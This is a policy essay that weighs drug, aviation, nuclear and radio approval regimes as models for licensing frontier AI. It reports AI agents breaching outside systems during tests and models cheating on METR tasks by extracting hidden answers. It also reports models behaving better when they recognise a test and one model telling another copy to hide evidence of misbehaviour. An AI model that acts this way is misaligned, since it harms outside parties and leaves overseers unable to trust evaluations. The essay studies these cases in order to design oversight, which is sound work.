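- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
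- depart from the methods used in the safety analysis.

Otherwise the operator can go ahead without an amendment, but it has to record why it didn't need one and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. This saves the agency a lot of work, but somebody has to check the operators' reasoning. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reviewed how the agency checked it and recommended stronger oversight, and NRC managers agreed.

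The FCC had to regulate radios that could be changed by loading new software. According to the FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001), a manufacturer that changed a transmitter's frequency, power or type of signal had to apply for a new approval and wait, but some new radios needed only new software to make such a change. The FCC (2001) had proposed a shorter procedure that would also spare manufacturers from relabelling their radios after each update.

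Under the current rule, the eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment*, anyone may change a transmitter's software without telling the FCC if the change does not affect its radio emissions. If new software takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequency, power or type of signal, the manufacturer must submit test results and receive an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable before loading the software. Hardware changes that make the emissions worse but keep them within the legal limits also need test results and an acknowledgement.

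### One model from January to June

Suppose a regulator approves a chatbot in January, along with its safeguards and tools. The file records the model's scores on tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking. Four changes follow the approval.

- In February the developer adds a filter that blocks a newly discovered jailbreak. The weights stay the same.
- In March the developer adds a tool that lets the chatbot run programs and act on websites. With the tool, it scores much higher on the hacking tests.
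- In April the developer trains the model further, and its scores on several dangerous skills rise a little.
- In June a software company fine-tunes the model on legal contracts and sells the result to law firms. Tests find no difference in its dangerous skills or its refusals.

The agencies' rules refer to properties such as purity and thrust, which a chatbot doesn't have, so applying them to one requires analogies. In the table, the model's weights correspond to a drug's active ingredient, and its scores on tests of dangerous skills correspond to a radio's emissions.

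| Change | FDA (drugs) | FAA | NRC | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Notify the agency and start at once | Wait for approval if the effect is appreciable | Go ahead and keep a record | Go ahead |
| New tool | Wait for approval | Wait for approval | Wait for a licence amendment | Submit tests and wait |
| More training | File a new application | Wait for approval, or apply for a new certificate | Wait for an amendment unless the increase in risk is minimal | Submit tests and wait |
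| Customer's fine-tune | The customer files its own application | Treat as a minor change | The developer keeps a record | The customer goes ahead |

The new tool would need permission under all four rules. A drug company would call it a new use, and a reactor operator would say it creates the possibility of a new type of accident. If permission were attached only to the weights, this change, the most dangerous of the four, would not need approval, because the weights have not changed since January.

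The FAA's rule is the least suitable for a filter that blocks a jailbreak. A change counts as major if its effect is large, even if it makes the aircraft safer, so a very effective safety patch would have to wait for approval. That wait would do harm if people were already using the jailbreak. The FDA's exception for stronger warnings would suit AI better. The developer would install the filter at once and submit its tests, and the regulator could reverse the change if the filter caused new problems.

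If the regulator treated every new set of weights as a new active ingredient, a developer that trained an approved model further would need a new application for even a trivial update. A change control plan like those for AI medical devices would avoid this. The developer would describe the training and agree with the regulator on limits for the test scores beforehand, and it could release the updated model if the scores stayed within them. But a skin-cancer program does one task, so its manufacturer knows which errors to test for, whereas more training could give a chatbot a dangerous skill that the plan did not mention. The plan would therefore need to include a broad set of tests and require the developer to return to the regulator if anything unexpected appeared.

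The NRC's rule would give an AI developer less freedom than it gives a reactor operator. Without a risk model like the operator's, a developer could not justify calling an increase in risk minimal, so it would have to ask for permission each time or guess.

The customer's fine-tune would need more attention if it had weakened the model's refusals. Under the FAA's approach, the software company would need its own supplemental certificate, which makes sense because it knows what it changed and who its customers are. Under the NRC's approach, the developer would stay responsible as the licence holder, which is more practical if the fine-tuned model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can test it. A regulator might need both approaches, since a small company may be unable to test for biological or cyber risks. Neither works well for published weights, because the developer may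 never learn who has changed them.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a developer needs no permission for an update that raises the risk by less than 5 per cent, and makes 12 updates that each raise it by 4 per cent. The risk is then 60 per cent higher than it was originally (1.04¹² = 1.60). The NRC's rule has this problem in principle, because the operator compares each change with a safety analysis that already includes the earlier changes. An AI regulator could avoid it by requiring developers to compare every update with the last version the regulator examined. The FAA does something similar when it considers a change together with the earlier ones.

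### Permission to train, to use or to release

Drug approval mainly controls what can be sold, while nuclear licensing starts before construction. This is partly because an unsold drug does little harm. Carpenter and Ezell note that it sits on the shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it for another purpose. But someone can steal an unreleased AI model, or its developer can use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval for a large training run, for some later modifications, or for operating a data centre that trains and stores regulated models.

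In 2024 there was little direct evidence that a model could harm outsiders before its release, but by the end of 2026 there was much more. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. In August OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had found that its own agents probably carried out the attack during a test of their cyber skills. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

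These incidents were far less serious than the disasters that licensing proposals are meant to prevent. But the harm did not depend on customers using the models, so a ban on release would not have prevented it. A law that only required more testing before release could lead to more of these incidents, because developers would run more tests of dangerous skills.

The FDA and the NRC both treat testing as a risk in itself. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to give people an experimental drug, months or years before it applies to sell the drug. The NRC's 50.59 rule applies to tests and experiments as well as changes, so an operator may need a licence amendment before using equipment in a way the safety analysis does not cover. People who describe the FDA model as approval before sale tend to leave out the permission to test, which may be more useful for AI.

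| Permission comes before | What the regulator could examine | What the permission could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's plans, forecasts and security | The model's actual abilities |
| Internal use | Early test results, and which systems the model can reach | Harm during training, and most misuse by the public |
| Release | Full test results and the final safeguards | Theft, and harm from testing or internal use |

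If developers needed permission to train a model, the regulator would act before there was a model to steal, but it would have to rely on forecasts of what the model could do. If it refused a run because it expected the model to be dangerous, nobody would find out whether the forecast was right. Its decisions would be easier to justify if it judged only the developer's precautions. Those precautions have to cover more than theft, because developers now train models partly by letting them attempt tasks with software tools, and a model with those tools may reach outside systems before training ends.

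Internal use is the hardest stage to define. A researcher who types a question into a half-trained model is using it, and a developer could not seek approval each time. The regulator needs a more consequential trigger, such as the first time a model can act on the internet or change the company's own software without a person approving each step. This would roughly correspond to the first dose given to a human volunteer in a drug trial. Because the trigger would depend on what the model can affect, the regulator could apply it before anyone had measured all the model's capabilities.

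Many of the main proposals are weaker on development and internal use than on release. The June executive order offers a review before release. ControlAI and *Certified Safe*, by contrast, would require permission before training. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could restrict internal use or development in an emergency, but developers would not need prior permission.

Anthropic's framework would cover internal use mainly through developers' six-monthly risk reports, so the public might learn of a risky internal model months after employees had started using it. The agency's main remedy would be a ban on "deployment of further covered models", but the framework leaves unclear whether that includes internal use. Congress could write the ban to include it, since the framework elsewhere refers to models that a developer "deploys internally".

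The framework's definition of a reportable incident has a related gap. It includes stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in to another company's systems during a test might not fit any of these, in which case the framework would not require the developer to report it. Lawmakers could easily fix this by adding unauthorised access to outside systems to the list.

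Preventing such a break-in would take a rule that applies before the test begins. The rule could be fairly simple, because an inspector can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet without knowing how capable the model is. Deciding whether the model is safe to release is much harder.

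## Whether tests can show that a general-purpose model is safe enough

To approve a release, a regulator would have to interpret the developer's test results. The best possible result in most safety tests is that nothing bad happens. How much this proves depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble real use.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it. Each patient has a 1 − p chance of escaping harm, so the chance that all n patients in a trial escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a trial without a single injury would take extraordinary luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent and reject any value of p that would make a clean trial less likely than that. The highest value they cannot reject is the one for which

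(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Regulators require its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

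If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers a given harm, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 1,000, so a million later patients could still suffer up to 1,000 cases. The FDA generally asks for fewer patients. For drugs taken for six months or more against non-life-threatening conditions, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends 1,500, which gives a limit of 1 in 500. Only 100 of them need to take the drug for a full year, so a harm that takes a year to appear could affect almost 3 per cent of patients without showing up in the trial.

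The FDA admits that no trial before approval can be large enough to reveal every problem. It accepts smaller trials for deadly diseases that have no good treatment, and it tolerates less uncertainty when a drug's benefits are small. How safe a drug must be therefore depends on how much it helps the patient, who also bears the risk. With AI, the benefits and risks may fall on different people, since the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that the attacker used to help plan it.

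The FAA's limit is much stricter, at 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion flight hours without such a failure would show only that the rate is below 3 per billion, which is not enough to show that the limit is met.

Suppose an AI model answers a billion requests a day, and testers check a million at random and find no dangerous answers. The rate is then below 3 in a million, but that still allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To show that the average is less than one a day, the testers would need 3 billion answers with no dangerous ones among them, or three days' traffic. A developer could run that many tests, but they would be expensive.

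Judging the answers is harder than producing them. If an automatic grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before giving much weight to a count of zero.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The rule of three assumes that later use will resemble the tests. This is roughly true of a drug if the trial patients are like the patients who will take it, but it is not true of a model that someone wants to misuse, because that person keeps searching for a request that works.

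By the same arithmetic, if a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A program sending two requests a second could make that many attempts in just over four hours. The attacker can then reuse the successful prompt or post it online. The safeguard may fail nearly every time for anyone who copies the prompt, even though the average failure rate across all users has hardly changed.

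Red-teaming suits this problem better than random sampling because testers, like attackers, search for the worst case. But it has no equivalent of random sampling's 3/n bound on the failure rate. If ten experts spend a week without finding a jailbreak, nobody can calculate the chance that thousands of users will also fail over the next year, because the experts' attempts are not a random sample of what those users will try. The regulator learns only that breaking the safeguard probably takes more than a week of similar effort.

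### Risk and uncertainty

Carpenter and Ezell raise a more basic objection. Drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined harms, and frontier AI may offer neither.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, because the possible outcomes and their odds are known. Under uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Drug safety deals largely with risk. For example, a subfield studies how cancer drugs affect the heart. An attack on a power grid with a model's help is closer to uncertainty. It is easy to describe, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it will happen.

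Carpenter and Ezell think some AI harms may be even harder to test for, because nobody has imagined them yet. They compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators used before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices, so passing them gave false comfort.

The difference between drugs and general-purpose models is one of degree. The FDA says that nobody can predict every important risk of a drug either, and few doctors expected thalidomide to cause birth defects. But doctors can stop prescribing a drug once they discover the harm. Carpenter and Ezell describe some AI risks as contagious, which would make discovering them late much more dangerous.

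They also warn against the opposite mistake, which is to apply the strictest possible rule whenever somebody imagines a new model ending the world. Somebody can always imagine that, so the regulator would approve nothing. It should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

Researchers can study some AI harms much as drug companies study side effects. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.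 Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the people who judged their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent).

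The trial was too small to show that AI gives no help. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, it would have needed around 900 people for a 90 per cent chance. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

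Other measurements point to a modest benefit. With AI, 69 per cent of people grew the cells, against 55 per cent without it, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis in which they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

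The trial also casts doubt on written tests of biological knowledge, which are cheaper to run. The best models outperform experts on these tests, but in the trial they often supplied incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A regulator that relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated how much these models could help a beginner.

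The result is not a reliable guide to current models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the study appeared in February 2026. An eight-week trial that takes another six months to publish cannot keep up with the release of new models. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and a more practised user, or one with specialised biology software, might do better.

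### Ten attempts to take over a network

Cyber tests are quicker because they run entirely on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

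Ten attempts give only a rough measurement. If both versions had the same success rate of 45 per cent, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version was probably better, because it also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to take over a second network, which no model had beaten before. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are just as rough. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's result as 2 of 10, but AISI's later post gives 3 of 10.

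A success in such a test proves more than a failure. One completed attack shows that the model can carry out the attack, at least on a network like this one. But a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This figure comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. The model might also succeed with more computing power. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and results were still improving at that limit.

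The first version of Mythos Preview could not take over the second network. If a regulator had approved the model on that basis and let the developer update it freely, a more dangerous model would soon have been on the market.

Even the successes do not show what would happen in a real attack, because nobody was defending AISI's networks and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but caused no catastrophe when it went on sale. This is some evidence that test scores exaggerate the immediate danger, but it covers only a short period.

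AISI's shorter tasks are now too easy to measure the abilities of the best models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest of these tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI can compare models only by limiting how much text they process, which understates what they can do. AISI is now developing networks with active defences.

### Three results for one model

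A regulator would also have to decide how to score a model that cheats. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
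| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

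METR usually counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheated more could look less capable. This method makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much work a model can do without cheating, but less sense for a safety regulator, because the ability to get around restrictions is part of the danger.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but relying on a trend gives a regulator little protection against the models it most needs to catch, which are those that depart from the trend.

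### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task. Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test. But the model also became more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, and might not last outside them.

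Models can come to mention tests more often even without safety training. In a separate run, OpenAI trained a model only to become more capable, and the share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. This was a single run, and OpenAI counted only what the model wrote down. The models Apollo Research studied often misjudged the purpose of a test, and sometimes misbehaved after judging it correctly. OpenAI later found that reasoning about tests increased during training in o3 and newer models, and says that awareness of tests has already influenced some evaluation results.

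Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8 per cent if it recognises 2 per cent of tests, 7.9 per cent if it recognises 20.6 per cent, and 0.1 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent. In the last case the model will look almost perfectly safe, although it behaves no better in ordinary use. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

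METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Fewer side effects in a drug trial are good news, but if a future AI model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether it has, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

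In July 2026, Apollo Research called for outside assessment of training runs to become standard practice. It reported that month that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they expect a grader to reward. An assessor who followed the training might see when that tendency appeared, which is hard to work out from the finished model.

### Ruling out named dangers

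Supporters of approval can reply that a regulator could rule out a short list of disasters and leave other harms to other laws, rather than prove a model safe in every respect. Anthropic's framework, for example, lists four risks. The regulator could then ask narrower questions, such as whether beginners do better in a laboratory with the model than without it.

This argument works well for a model that is far from dangerous. If a model cannot manage the early steps of an attack, nobody needs to estimate the probability that it will complete one. But the best models can now complete AISI's simulated attacks, so their developers can no longer rely on this argument in cybersecurity. They would have to show that their safeguards work, and the regulator would again have to ask whether its testers had searched for ways around them as hard as an attacker would.

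A list also leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Lawmakers could add to it after each new kind of incident, but this works only if the first incident is not a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a problem for any regulator that plans to learn from experience, because the most severe harms might be hard to recover from.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

A safety case allows a developer to combine several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. Carpenter and Ezell cite work on safety cases among the new ways of documenting AI tests. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not enable an amateur to make a dangerous virus. It might support this with four smaller claims:

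- Most amateurs fail in the laboratory even with the model's help, as shown by a trial like Hong and colleagues'.
- The model's filters block most dangerous questions, as shown by red-teaming.
- The company notices and closes the accounts of people who keep asking, as shown by exercises in which testers pose as attackers.
- Nobody can steal the model and remove its filters, as shown by a security audit.

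Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the filters, the same chance of getting past the account checks and the same chance of succeeding in the laboratory. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall. But if 2 per cent of attackers can disguise their questions well enough to get past both the filters and the account checks every time, the average chance across all attackers rises to about 3 in 1,000.

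The barriers are especially likely to fail together if the developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

A safety case makes it easier to find such weaknesses, because the developer has to write down how the evidence supports the conclusion. A reviewer can then ask whether each claim would still hold if the model had recognised that it was being tested. But a developer can write a persuasive case for a conclusion it has already reached, so the method depends heavily on reviewers who know how to challenge the case.

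### What required testing did for pharmacology

AI testing is primitive, but so was drug testing when Congress first required it. The AI Now Institute argues that the requirement led companies to find out how their drugs worked, and an AI regulator might likewise lead developers to find out how their models work.

The history partly supports this argument. Experience at the FDA spurred research into stand-in end points such as tumour growth, and in some fields the agency now approves most or all new drugs using such end points. Carpenter and Ezell also report that European regulators, which once accepted weaker evidence than the FDA, moved towards American standards. Many observers now consider the European regulators stricter than the FDA.

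AI researchers are developing stand-ins of their own. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so it can see progress before any model finishes the attack. For the same reason, Hong and colleagues tracked how far each beginner got. But a stand-in is useful only if it predicts the real harm, and the written biology tests did not predict success in the laboratory. Medical researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrank went on to live longer, but AI researchers have no such data on catastrophes.

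Drug approval also took most of a century to develop. The pharmacology argument is therefore a good reason to require AI tests now, but it does not show that today's tests are good enough to base an approval on.

### The method of proof that transfers best

Each agency's way of establishing safety depends on something that is missing or doubtful for frontier models.

| Agency | Main evidence of safety | What is missing for a frontier model |
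|---|---|---|
| FDA | Trials on a sample of patients | Harms that testers can count, and the same behaviour in tests and in use |
| FAA | Failure rates of parts, and software that engineers can trace to its requirements | An explanation of how the model's parts produce its behaviour |
| NRC | Calculated risks, and barriers that hold in an assumed accident | A reasonably complete list of accidents, and a limit on the worst one |
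| FCC | Emissions measured against a published limit | An agreed unit of danger, and a limit |

The most useful method comes from early nuclear regulators, who assumed a severe accident and checked the plant's defences against it. An AI regulator could assume that an attacker has found a jailbreak, or that the model is trying to escape its developer's control. The developer would then have to show that the remaining barriers would prevent a disaster.

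The regulator would not need to know how likely a jailbreak was, and the evidence would depend less on how the model behaved in tests. The FDA's methods would still help test individual claims, because a randomised trial is the best way to measure how much a model helps a beginner.

The assumptions about accidents must not be so pessimistic that no model could pass. The method also needs barriers outside the model, such as account checks, which a developer loses once it publishes the weights. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to rely mainly on evidence that the model cannot do serious harm. Current tests are much better at showing that a model can do such harm than at showing that it cannot.

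## Where the technical staff would come from

An AI regulator would need reviewers who can find the weak points in a safety case, and most people with that skill work for AI developers. For technical reviews, the FDA and NRC employ many experts of their own, the FAA relies heavily on manufacturers' employees, and the FCC relies on private laboratories.

### Staff, budgets and fees

The figures below are rounded and date from about 2025.

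| Agency | Staff | Yearly budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 19,000, before cuts in 2025 | $7 billion | Industry fees cover nearly half, and about two-thirds of the work on human drugs |
| FAA | 45,000, mostly in air traffic control | $20 billion | Mostly taxes on air tickets and fuel |
| NRC | 2,900 | $940 million | Fees from licensees and applicants cover more than 80 per cent |
| FCC | 1,500 | $390 million | Fees from communications companies cover nearly everything |

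Only some of these people examine products. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, roughly estimate that the government has 1,800 people checking the safety of aircraft and 1,200 checking medical devices, but fewer than 30 checking radio devices.

In fiscal 2026, a drug company paid the FDA about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Every five years the FDA negotiates the fees and its review deadlines with the industry, and Congress must then renew the law that authorizes the fees. The FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding above a set level.

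Fees do not protect an agency from political decisions. In 2025 the Trump administration announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but they depend on other staff, and the FDA soon asked some dismissed employees to return. The NRC had lost about 200 people by that autumn.

The FDA also consults advisory committees of outside doctors and scientists, who discuss difficult drugs in public and take a nonbinding vote. In 2020, none of the 11 members of one committee accepted the main trial offered as evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA approved the drug anyway, and three members resigned. An AI regulator could consult university researchers in the same way, but it would have trouble finding experts with no ties to a developer.

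The FCC needs so few people because private laboratories measure radio emissions by standard methods. But it can lose track of who does the testing. In 2025 it said that about three-quarters of the electronics sold in America were tested in laboratories in China, and it voted to exclude laboratories that foreign adversaries control.

### How the FAA delegates

The FAA has let private engineers make findings on its behalf for decades. Large manufacturers now have an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of company employees does this work. A typical project has five steps:

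1. The FAA authorises the unit and approves a manual that sets out what its members may do.
2. The company submits its certification plans. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the unit, depending on the risk and the company's experience.
3. The company's engineers design the part, test it and write up the results.
4. A unit member checks the results and, if they meet the rule, signs a finding of compliance for the FAA.
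5. FAA staff audit the unit and can take back any finding. The FAA issues the type certificate itself.

The unit cannot write special conditions or grant exemptions. It applies standards the FAA has already set, so copying this system for AI would require standards that do not yet exist.

Members of a manufacturer's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit have to act for the FAA when they make a finding, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them. Before the FAA created ODAs in 2005, individual engineers with similar powers usually answered to an FAA adviser. Under an ODA, unit members answered mainly to company managers.

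### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air jet until the jet hit the sea. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines jet on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

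Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change. But the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

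The inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would rarely activate, so the FAA paid it little attention. The agency at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor, because the FAA bans designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. U.S. House investigators found that several Boeing employees who represented the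 FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

The House investigators also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. An international panel of aviation regulators separately found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers. The office had about 45 people to supervise a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500.

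### Would the FAA have done better alone?

Some of the worst mistakes involved decisions the FAA had kept for itself rather than delegated. One was how much training pilots needed, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the officials who made that decision. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

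The FAA also relied on delegation while flying was very safe. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, a period when company employees made most of the certification findings. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the FAA should keep delegating and improve the system. The FAA could hardly have stopped delegating without hiring thousands of engineers.

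Delegation is harder to justify for new features than for routine ones. The FAA was supposed to make the riskiest findings itself, but it learned which ones were risky largely from Boeing. Once Boeing had described MCAS as minor, the FAA had little reason to look closer. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it let a developer test its own model and also relied on the developer to identify dangerous abilities.

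Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, the law:

- requires the FAA to approve each new unit member and to assign FAA advisers to the unit
- bans managers from interfering with unit members' work, and protects members' right to talk to the FAA
- requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot
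- stops the FAA from delegating findings on new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

The last rule would be the most useful for AI, but the regulator could delegate little at first because much about each frontier model is new. It could let developers run standard tests and then check their records, but it would need its own experts for anything unfamiliar.

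The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019. It gave back part of that power in September 2025, with FAA inspectors and Boeing employees issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two at each site. The operator must give them an office and the same access as its regular employees. The inspectors watch tests, read maintenance records and walk through the plant, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices join them for technical inspections. The stationed inspectors may not own shares in the operator, and the NRC normally moves them to another site within seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

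Inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspectors had seen signs of boric acid but did not realise how serious they were. NRC staff had also drafted an order in 2001 to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of that year, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002.

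The inspectors had the access they needed, but they did not understand what they saw, and their managers acted too late. Both problems would be harder for an inspector at an AI company, because nobody has decades of experience with how frontier models fail.

### CAISI's budget and staff

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to an AI inspectorate. It tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). CAISI cannot demand a model or block one. Its official focus areas include promoting the use of American AI at home and abroad, according to slides by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which houses it.

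CAISI has about $15 million a year, a third of it from a temporary loan, according to the think tank IFP. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million to do everything the government has already asked of it. IFP assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other expenses, then adds 10 per cent for overheads and a further 18 per cent for contracts, grants and computing. On those assumptions, $15 million would pay for about 33 people, $27 million for 59 and $84 million for 185.

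If the government recovered the whole $84 million from the five companies with agreements, each would pay about $17 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of $1 billion, the annual research spending at which a developer would come under Anthropic's framework, so the cost is no reason to keep CAISI small.

Britain's AISI has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing. That comparison overstates the gap between the two countries, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country. But Britain still spends several times as much as CAISI in absolute terms.

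Money alone would not get CAISI the people it needs. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, while leading developers often offer researchers two or three times as much, plus shares. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. But some experts will accept less for public work. AISI has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though its advertised pay has topped out at about £145,000.

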